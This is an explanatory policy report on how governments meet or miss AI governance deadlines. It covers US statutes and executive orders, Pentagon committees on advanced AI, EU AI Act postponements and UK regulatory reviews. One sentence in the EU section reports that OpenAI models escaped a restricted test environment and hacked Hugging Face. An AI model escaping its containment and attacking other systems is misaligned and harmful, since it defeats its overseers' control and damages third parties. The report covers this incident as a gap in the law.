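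White House attention is the best-supported explanation for the improvement. OMB appointed a director for AI, the order created a White House council to coordinate agencies, and a central website listed officers and plans. Compliance was also highest among the 24 large agencies, which had extra duties under the order and memorandum, and much lower among agencies further from the centre of government. But the large agencies also had the most staff. Wang and colleagues warn that the improvement is hard to attribute because public attention to AI rose so much over the same period.

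Agencies did less well on substance. Of the 42 that published full plans, 37 described an internal board to govern AI, which is fairly easy to set up. Twenty-five reported writing guidance on generative AI, which produces text and images, but only 14 had specified safeguards for its use and nine explained how those safeguards worked. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. About two-thirds of agencies requested no money specifically for AI in their budgets for the 2025 financial year, and outside the Defense Department the average request to support a chief AI officer was $270,000.

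The team concluded from its interviews that short reporting deadlines had distracted from the wider purpose of the role and risked encouraging "compliance theater". This is a drawback of deadlines but not a decisive one, because in 2022 most agencies had published nothing, and outsiders can at least criticise a thin plan once it exists.

### Repeal, and the duties that remained

President Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered OMB to revise its memoranda, and OMB replaced both on 3 April. One of the old memoranda had required large agencies to publish AI strategies by 28 March 2025. Its replacement moved the deadline to 30 September without a vote in Congress.

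Agencies met presidential deadlines more often than those in the Act, but presidential deadlines lasted only as long as a president wanted them. The Act's duties survived the change of government even though agencies had missed every date in it. This comparison rests on only four statutory dates, and two offices were mainly responsible for missing them. US agencies also miss many of the deadlines that Congress sets on other subjects.

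Agencies also missed deadlines in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The law required a voluntary framework for managing AI risks by 1 January 2023, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published it a few weeks late. The act also required a new advisory committee to report by 1 January 2022, but the committee did not exist until April 2022 and published its first yearly report in May 2023.

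GAO then listed the AI duties still in force across the government and found 94 as of July 2025. None came from order 14110. Of the 94, 35 rest on statutes, 21 on executive orders and 38 on OMB memoranda, so the White House could withdraw 59 without Congress's approval. But both orders that Lawrence and colleagues audited were still in force after two changes of president, and one still directs a committee to advise a council that no longer exists.

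The AI in Government Act accounts for three of the 94 requirements. It told agencies to publish new plans by 30 September 2025, and it requires OMB to update its guidance by 3 April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. A president can't cancel these duties, but OMB decides most of what the guidance contains. For example, the Biden memorandum required extra safeguards when an AI system controlled or significantly influenced decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump memorandum requires them when the system's output is the principal basis for such a decision.

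Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see what difference this made. Agencies kept 175 of the flagged uses in the stricter category and moved 32 out of it. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 moves by saying that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

The Trump administration kept the chief AI officers and the inventories. Agencies reported over 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, although clearer instructions account for part of the rise. For more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation, however, agencies left out some of the risk information that OMB requires. Agencies have also been slow to correct older failings. In its December 2023 report, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for fully meeting their AI duties,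 and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four.

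## The Pentagon committee on advanced AI and the White House deadlines of 2026

Most of the AI duties Congress had previously imposed concerned tools that agencies already used. In December 2025 it added one about AI more advanced than any that then existed. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, requires the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* cites IBM's definition of AGI, a hypothetical stage at which an AI system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities on any task. The act uses the term four times but never defines it.

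In the same months, President Trump set his own AI deadlines in two executive orders. Agencies missed several deadlines in the first. Officials said they had met the main deadline in the second, but they did not publish what they had produced.

### A committee with three dates

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, required the defence secretary to set up the steering committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the section lapses on 31 December 2027. The April deadline came from *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), a bill introduced in the Senate in July 2025, when the date was eight months away. Congress kept the date, but the act became law only on 18 December, which left the department fifteen weeks.

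The committee has thirteen named members, including the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and must meet at least every three months. Its report must cover six subjects:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including AGI;
- a forecast of the models and technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and new chip designs;
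- the likely progress of adversaries, including any attempt to build AGI;
- the effects on commanders of putting advanced AI into military networks;
- a strategy for adoption and oversight, with safeguards for human decision-making, ways for people to override the AI, resource needs and measurable goals;
- the threats from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and options for defending against them.

The list is demanding, and a thorough report on it would be worth reading. But the deputy secretary has to report the committee's "findings" on these matters, and could probably do so by summarising the policy and strategy without attaching either.

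### What the act leaves out

The section gives the committee no staff or budget, and it doesn't require the department to announce that the committee exists or has met. The deputy secretary co-chairs the committee and also submits its report, so there is no independent reviewer. Nobody has to reply to the report, and submitting it late has no automatic consequence.

Section 1535 does not withhold any money, though Congress used that stronger measure elsewhere in the same act. Section 1509 limits the money for a military command-and-control programme until the defence secretary provides a framework for guiding investment in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

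The end date further weakens the duty to report. All the section's requirements, apparently including that duty, end on 31 December 2027, so if the Pentagon stalled for eleven months, it would no longer owe Congress a report.

The act requires the deputy secretary to make the unclassified part of the report public, but it sets no separate date for publication and lets the department decide what goes into a classified annex.

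### Box-ticking or a push

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, explain how such a committee could become a formality. Its members have full schedules and no extra staff, so they may hand the work to subordinates with narrower responsibilities. The subordinates could draft a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later. At the minimum pace, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

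The commentary also gives reasons why the committee could work. Pentagon programmes compete for money and leaders' attention, and a date on which the deputy secretary must answer to Congress strengthens AGI's claim to both. The commentary cites earlier Pentagon committees on software and autonomous systems as precedents, but not what they achieved. Its better evidence is a letter that Senator Jim Banks sent in March 2026, asking the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for a staff briefing within 60 days on his plans for the committee. The commentary argues that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep AGI high on the department's list of priorities. It also suggests that Congress use letters and hearings to make the committee carry out its findings during 2027, when the act requires only meetings.

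This is a reasonable hope, but it rests on police-patrol oversight, and outsiders have little to raise an alarm about until a report appears.

### No public sign of the committee

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by 30 June 2026 showing whether the department had set up the committee or held a meeting, and none seems to have appeared since. They rightly say this is not alarming in itself, because the department may have done the work without announcing it.

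Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer and a member of the committee by law, gave a statement to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) covers drone swarms, data centres, the 13,000 targets that AI systems had helped US forces strike in recent weeks, and the AI agents that staff use to search the US Code and so "meet legislative requirements in record time". It mentions neither the committee nor AGI. Officials write such statements to advertise results, so the omission is weak evidence that the committee didn't exist, but better evidence that AGI was not a priority. In his January strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

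Congress can revise the duty in the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, which it had not finished by mid-October. By then the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A House Armed Services subcommittee draft has sections on reporting AI incidents and deploying models rapidly. None of the provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe in the House and Senate versions changes the steering committee.

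One member proposed something more demanding. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an AGI preparedness programme under the chief AI officer. It would define AGI, set qualifications for staff and run war games. The department would report within 180 days, again 180 days later and then every year, and would have to explain any benchmark it had missed. These provisions would fill most of the gaps in section 1535, but the amendment would change an older law rather than section 1535 itself. Like section 1535, it has no penalty for a late report.

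### Section 1533 and the pace of new models

Section 1533 of the 2026 act covers AI that the Pentagon already uses. It creates a team to write a standard method for assessing AI models and requires the department to brief Congress as the work proceeds. The dates below come from AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), and the last column adds the 30 days the department has for each briefing.

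| Step | Due | Briefing due if the step is on time |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the team | 1 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Choose the offices that will lead on particular uses of AI | 1 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish the assessment method | 1 June 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Finish assessing major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | 31 January 2028 |

Basumallik and colleagues like the briefings and suggest that something similar would have helped with the steering committee. However, the drafting is flawed because the 30 days run from the completion of each step, not from its due date. A department that misses a step therefore owes Congress no briefing on the delay.

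The department also does not have to finish any assessment until January 2028, two years after the act passed. Anthropic released a public version of its Mythos model in June 2026, according to Gizmodo, and announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. At one top model every five months, Anthropic would release about five between the act's passage and the assessment deadline. If OpenAI and Google matched that pace, the total would be about fifteen. This is a low estimate, since it leaves out lesser models, anything released between those June and November dates, and every other developer.

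The Pentagon has to assess only the major systems it uses, not each of these models. According to Stanley's statement, the department's official AI platform already had over 1.2 million users in May 2026, more than a year before the assessment method is due. In June, Trump told Hegseth to revise procurement within 120 days so that the department could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the method for judging those models is due. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether the department would coordinate the procurement changes with the work on the method.

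They also point out that the assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and leave out those still in research. A powerful system available to a small unit could escape both tests. The campaign group ARI, which helped to keep the section in the final act, says the section puts oversight on a "durable institutional footing". The team lasts until the end of 2030, longer than the steering committee, but its standards may not be demanding, because Congress set no minimum for how well a model must perform.

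### State AI laws and the March deadline

A week before the defence act became law, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. As Baker Botts' *March 2026* (2026) explains, the order did not itself override any state law. It told federal agencies to prepare lawsuits, guidance and conditions on funding. Three of these tasks were due in 90 days, on 11 March 2026:

- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had to explain how that law applies to AI models and when it could override state laws.
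- The Commerce Department had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and flag the "onerous" ones to the Justice Department.
- Commerce also had to set rules tying federal broadband money to states' AI laws.

By 24 April the agencies had neither finished nor announced any of the three, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), so anything they delivered later was at least six weeks late. A spokesman for the trade commission said its statement would come "very soon", while Commerce did not respond. Commerce's delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which starts considering a national disclosure standard only 90 days after Commerce identifies the conflicting state laws.

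Officials did complete some easier tasks. The attorney general set up a task force to sue states, and in March the White House sent Congress a four-page recommendation for a federal law. The overdue tasks were much harder because each needed a new legal argument that could hold up in court. Ninety days may never have been enough time for that.

Even so, these failures weaken the best-supported explanation for agencies' good record in 2024, which is that they meet deadlines when the president cares about them. Trump plainly cared about state AI laws. A deadline in an executive order depends on the White House to enforce it. When Axios asked about the missed dates, a spokeswoman praised the administration's record and an official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. A president can let his own deadline pass without anyone's permission, but a department that misses a statutory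 deadline has at least broken the law.

### A testing framework that only companies have seen

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets AI companies volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting before release. O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) lists the first deadlines.

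| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Department of Homeland Security | Plan the cyber defence of federal systems and give hospitals, banks and utilities access to the latest models |
| 2 July | Treasury | Set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching software flaws |
| 2 July | Office of Management and Budget | Identify grants for AI tools that detect such flaws |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
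| 1 August | Treasury and two security agencies | Develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities |
| 1 August | The same three agencies | Design a voluntary framework that gives the government access to models up to 30 days before release |

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day several companies met officials in Washington to review what Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, called the current draft. Both accounts may be true, because officials can finish a document and still take comments on it. But nobody outside the meeting could check whether the framework had been finished on time, so the claim depends on the word of the officials responsible for meeting the deadline.

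Secrecy is justified for part of this work, because a published cyber test would help developers prepare for it and might also help attackers. The order classifies the testing process and the threshold for covered models. It does not classify the framework, which deals with matters such as confidentiality and who gets early access, but it does not require officials to publish it either. The official said of unclassified documents, "That doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

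People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This looks thin on substance, though the classified threshold may supply some of the missing detail. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible, which would leave less time to act on a bad result.

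The secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew too little about. Officials said they would hold a public event to promote the framework later that month. In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The White House had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

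Outsiders had fewer other sources of information by then. The Commerce Department's AI testing unit used to tell the public what it learned about models' capabilities, but a directive in June curbed its reporting, and order 14409 gave it no role. Despite its gaps, section 1535 is stronger than the order on this point, because if the Pentagon publishes nothing in the weeks after 31 January 2027, anyone can see that its AGI report is missing.

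## The EU AI Act and its postponed dates

Companies may be excused from meeting their deadlines when public bodies miss their own. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets deadlines for both. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. It sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. Companies were to comply in stages between February 2025 and August 2027. Before each stage, public bodies had to prepare the guidance, standards and enforcement offices that companies would rely on.

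Most of that preparation was late. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start, and postponed them to December 2027.

### Late groundwork

| Task | Responsible | Due | Delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | European Commission, with outside experts | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | Ten weeks |
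| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | European Commission | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | 15 weeks for the draft |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations | April 2025, later August 2025 | First standard in October 2026 | 18 months for the first |
| Naming of national authorities | 27 governments | 2 August 2025 | Nine governments had finished by 17 June 2026 | Over ten months for the other 18 |

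The Act itself set three of these dates. The date for the standards came from a request that the European Commission, the EU's executive, made in May 2023, before the Act passed. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards organisations missed both the original date and the extended one. Their first standard covers quality management, and they were still working on the rest.

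The newsletter datalawgy (2026) suggested in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that postponing the rules might make up for the late guidelines. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission has promised the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Each government had to name a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors who check some products. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most governments were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, judged that nine governments had named both authorities, twelve had got part of the way and six had named nobody.

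The law firm CMS disagrees, maintaining in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that all the governments sent in their lists as required. Both accounts may be right, because a government can notify the Commission of an authority before its parliament has given that authority any powers. CMS describes a German law on the subject that was still a draft. According to its website, the Commission can open infringement proceedings against a government that names no authority.

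### How the delays reached companies

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to work out whether its product counts as high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they pose no significant risk. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines to clarify such cases six months before the rules began, but it published the draft eleven weeks before.

If the product is high-risk, the company must manage its risks, check its data for bias and make it accurate and secure. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and the standards are meant to turn them into procedures that an engineer can follow. A company that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply. Without such a standard, the company has to devise its own proof of compliance, which the authority in each country may not accept.

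Some delays made others worse. A company selling face-recognition software can check its own product if it follows the standards. Without standards, it must hire an outside assessor, who can't start until a national authority has approved them. Many countries had not named that authority.

The standards are voluntary, so a company could lawfully meet the requirements in another way. Supporters of a delay therefore went slightly too far when they argued that companies could not comply with standards that did not exist. Legislators gave more careful reasons in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), where they wrote that the missing standards and authorities would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the rules and could raise costs significantly.

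If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that carry the same legal presumption. The preamble lists these specifications among the things that were late.

Companies that broke the rules after their deadline risked a fine, but the bodies responsible for the delay faced no penalty. Companies therefore had a strong reason to press for a later date, and the unfinished public work gave them a good argument for one.

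### From proposal to law

Companies asked for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 several dozen European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year delay, and a Commission spokesman ruled it out. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, said the high-risk stage should wait until its drawbacks were clearer.

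The European Commission changed course on 19 November with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Under the proposal, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. A similar arrangement would apply to AI inside regulated products, with a final date of 2 August 2028.

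Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, removed the condition and kept the final dates.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

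The new dates are therefore fixed, as the law firm Paul, Weiss stresses, and do not depend on the standards being ready. A conditional start would have spared companies from complying before the standards existed. But it would have let delays by the standards organisations postpone the rules automatically, up to the final date, and left companies unsure when to prepare. Fixed dates avoid both problems, though if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026. The final text asks the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time" but gives no date for the standards.

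Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus*. Parliament approved it in June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes as the very last minute. Until then, cautious companies had to keep preparing for the original deadline, even though almost everyone expected it to move.

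The postponement also exempts more systems permanently. The Act does not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a stand-alone system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

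### What Article 112 requires

Article 112, the Act's review clause, requires the Commission to reassess parts of the law on a schedule. The European Commission's *Article 112* gives the full schedule.

| Due | What the Commission must do |
|---|---|
| Every year after the Act's entry into force | Assess whether to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council |
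| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Report on wider categories of high-risk AI, transparency duties and the system of supervision |
| 2 August 2028 | Report on whether the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement unit, has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Publish a report on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Evaluate voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
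| 2 August 2029, then every four years | Publish a review of the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Report on enforcement |

Only the yearly assessment has fallen due so far. The first one was due by 1 August 2025, on the natural reading of the Act. The European Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026, more than nine months later. Officials had gathered most of their evidence by July 2025, so the delay came mainly after that.

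The report is much more substantial than many that governments write to meet a reporting duty. Officials consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. They set aside almost half of the incidents because the Act did not cover them or other EU laws already did. About 30% deserved closer analysis, and most of those involved practices that were banned or might need to be banned.

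They found one clear gap. The Act did not ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. They flagged several other subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, scams and political disinformation. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to produce malware, but the Commission thought other laws probably covered the danger and put the idea on the monitoring list too.

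Legislators closed the gap with the Omnibus, which bans both kinds of system from 2 December 2026. But negotiators reached their deal 13 days before the report came out, so the published report can hardly have prompted the ban, although officials may have passed on their analysis earlier. The review fulfilled the legal duty in substance, but late, and there is little sign that it caused the ban.

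### Reviews that come too early

In 2018 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances and administration, examined how the Commission reviewed existing laws. It found a well-established but incomplete system, partly because review clauses did not always make clear what sort of review they required or what it should produce. Article 112 is better on most points, since it names subjects, sets dates and requires the AI Office to develop a method. But it sets no calendar date for the yearly duty, requires only some of the reports to be public, and requires the Commission to propose amendments only "where appropriate" or "if necessary". No independent reviewer checks the Commission's work, even when the subject is its own AI Office, and Parliament and the Council have no duty to reply.

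Legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the reviews, which has created a further problem. The reports due on 2 August 2028 must consider the fines that countries have imposed and the resources of their authorities. By then the rules for stand-alone systems will have applied for eight months, and the rules for AI in products will start that same day.

The first yearly assessment was also limited by lack of experience. Most participating governments saw no need to change the lists, often because the rules had barely begun to apply, and the Commission agreed that a fuller evaluation would have to wait. The next assessment is due in 2026, but it can hardly cover high-risk systems in more depth, because the rules for them still won't apply.

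The schedule is weaker for frontier AI. The yearly assessment covers banned practices and high-risk uses, so the Commission does not have to review the rules for general-purpose models as a whole until August 2029. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article which found that the breach was hard to deal with under the Act because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission may propose an amendment on this at any time, but it has no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

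### A sensible correction or a retreat

By the summer of 2026 there was a strong practical case for postponing the rules. Only nine countries had both authorities in place, so enforcement would have depended heavily on where a company operated. Small firms without lawyers would have struggled most to prove compliance without standards. The Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, argues that the extra time lets the standards committee finish. As of October, more than two months after the original start date, companies still had only one standard.

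The case looks weaker from April 2025, when the standards first fell behind schedule and the companies' deadline was still 16 months away. The Commission could have begun writing common specifications, put more people on the guidelines, or taken the slowest governments to court. Instead, it extended the standards deadline by four months and missed its own deadline for the guidelines the following February. The original timetable was ambitious, but decisions made after the Act passed helped make it unrealistic.

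The Omnibus changed the Act's requirements as well as its dates. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough. That duty had applied since February 2025 and needed no technical standard, but the Omnibus reduced it to taking measures that support staff in learning about AI. Legislators also moved machinery from the main high-risk regime to separate safety requirements. These changes suggest that worries about cost and competitiveness mattered alongside the missing standards. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, fears about competitiveness slowed the Act down, as did shortages of staff and money.

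Some critics think the delay did too little for companies. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and argues that the EU has only gained time. Others want the Act enforced in full. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement. If Raposo is right, companies will have the same complaints in late 2027, and they will know that legislators have moved the date before.

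The EU kept its dates for general-purpose models, which is evidence that its legislated dates don't always slip. The code of practice was ten weeks late, but it appeared three weeks before the rules for those models took effect, on schedule, on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, also on schedule, and by November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Enforcement may still be thin because the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit.

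Several things probably helped. The Commission itself ran the drafting of the code, whereas the high-risk rules depended on two standards organisations and 27 governments. Few developers make general-purpose models, so the Commission also had far fewer companies to prepare. And the schedule had enough time in it for the code to be ready despite a ten-week delay.

The Omnibus leaves little room for another delay. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the rules for stand-alone systems start three months later. If this guidance is as late as the draft guidelines on high-risk systems were, it will appear in mid-December 2027, about two weeks after companies have to comply.

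## UK regulations that must be reviewed every five years

Since 2015, Britain has put review clauses into most new regulations that affect business. These clauses have a much longer record than the EU's, which belongs to a single law and has barely begun to operate, but that record is poor. If Parliament passed an AI law that let ministers set testing rules for developers, those rules would normally carry the same clause.

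### What the Act requires

Ministers make most detailed British rules, known as secondary legislation, under powers that an Act of Parliament gives them. When these rules regulate businesses or voluntary bodies, sections 28 to 31 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 require the minister either to include a review clause or to publish a statement explaining why a review is not appropriate. The Act's two examples of an acceptable reason are that the rule has too little economic effect to justify a review and that people have an exceptional need for long-term certainty. According to the Act's official notes, the duty does not cover taxes, procurement, grants or rules that will expire within five years.

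The first review is due within five years of the regulation taking effect, and later ones at intervals of no more than five years. Each must answer four questions:

- What are the regulation's objectives?
- How far has it achieved them?
- Are those objectives still appropriate?
- If so, could a less burdensome rule achieve them?

Departments therefore have to consider whether a lighter rule would do, but not whether they need a stronger one. They can still recommend a stronger one. For example, a review of the rules on microchipping dogs proposed covering cats as well, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024).

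The department that made the regulation also writes the review. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which also checks impact assessments of new rules, then rates some reviews as fit for purpose or not. It sees only reviews of regulations whose expected effect on business exceeded a threshold, formerly £5 million a year and now £10 million. The environment department, Defra, published 64 reviews between the start of 2023 and February 2025. The committee had scrutinised ten of them, according to its *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025).

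### A record of missed dates

In that post the committee said that departments complete fewer than 40% of reviews by the deadline, a figure it first reported in 2021. It also compared the 30 reviews it had received since the start of 2021 with 140 assessments of new regulations over the same period. That comparison overstates the shortfall, because a regulation assessed in 2021 would not usually need a review until 2026 or later.

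In March 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection, an independent watchdog, reported that the government had failed to publish at least 80 reviews of environmental law. It singled out Defra, which had a backlog of 56. A month later the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, counted a backlog of 63 at Defra. Defra itself may not have known the right number. In its formal reply to the watchdog, it said it was using outside lawyers to make sure it had found every review it owed.

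The reply also promised a deadline for each overdue review, a digital tool to track them and regular reports to the department's most senior official. The environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey, told Parliament that the failure was unacceptable and promised to clear the backlog by the end of 2024. Defra published 25 reviews in 2023 and 37 in 2024. It missed Coffey's deadline, with ten reviews still outstanding in April 2025, but it had done more in two years than most departments. An independent reviewer had found the failure, and the law required ministers to answer its report. The 2015 Act provided for neither an independent reviewer nor a duty on ministers to respond.

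### A league table of late departments

The government then asked the committee to publish figures for every department, hoping that publicity would improve compliance. The first table, in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025), appeared that April and listed 85 outstanding reviews. The Department for Transport was responsible for over 40% of them. Stephen Gibson, the committee's chair, wrote to the heads of the eight departments with the most outstanding reviews, asking them to commit to clearing their backlogs.

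The Regulatory Policy Committee has updated the count three times, in *Post-implementation reviews* (2025), *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) and Gibson's *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026). The table shows the counts for six departments and the total for the whole government.

| Department | Promised to finish by | April 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
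|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | June 2025, then March 2027 | 36 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Environment (Defra) | End of 2024, then "the earliest opportunity" | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Business and Trade | July 2025, then April 2026 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Energy | Autumn 2025, then April 2026 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Housing | No date, then November 2026 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Treasury | "In due course" | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
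| Whole government | | 85 | 47 | 47 | 40 |

The Business and Trade department merged into a larger one in summer 2026, and its last figure covers only the regulations it brought along.

The table seems to have worked quickly at first. Transport finished 26 of its 36 overdue reviews in about three months, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). The department therefore did not lack evidence or skill. Either the drafts were nearly ready or the reviews were quick to write, and in both cases they were overdue because nobody senior had asked for them. The table was not responsible for all of the progress, because the committee had already praised Transport in February for working on its reviews, and Defra's recovery began two years before the table existed.

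The number of overdue reviews then stopped falling. It was the same in May 2026 as in December because reviews were becoming overdue as fast as departments cleared old ones. Business and Trade had four new late reviews in May, which it blamed on related work that had to come first. Departments get a reminder 12 months before each review is due, so these missed deadlines were not oversights. Between May and November, Transport completed seven of its nine overdue reviews, but four more became overdue, so its total fell by only three. Those four had already been through the committee and only needed publishing.

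Publicity also had no visible effect on some departments. Housing has had six overdue reviews in every count, and the Food Standards Agency had six in both May and November. Most of the departments that gave a target date missed it, and Energy missed two before clearing its backlog.

*Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026*, the government's list for May 2026, names each regulation but gives no due dates. A review that is one month late therefore looks the same as one that is five years late, which makes it harder to embarrass those responsible for the longest delays. Of the 47 regulations listed, 22 date from 2015 or 2016. Some of those may be waiting for a second review, and others may never have had a first.

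### Reviews that find a fault and change nothing

A department could clear its backlog of reviews without improving any regulations. In *From review to reform* (June 2026), the Regulatory Policy Committee says it has seen many reviews that recommended a change, with good evidence, but led to no action. It wants every such recommendation to have a timetable, a named official responsible for it and a way to track progress.

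The post gives no count and names no regulation, so the scale of the problem is uncertain. *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) quotes the committee as saying in 2021 that reviews "very rarely" lead to changes in the regulation. The committee later estimated that about a third of reviews recommend revision. It had seen only 30 or so reviews by then, so there were roughly ten such recommendations, too few to support a firm conclusion about how often departments ignore them.

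The committee goes too far when it says that reviews by themselves provide no benefit. If a department finds that a rule is working, it should leave the rule alone, and companies that must follow the rule learn that it is likely to stay. The concern should be with reviews that find a fault.

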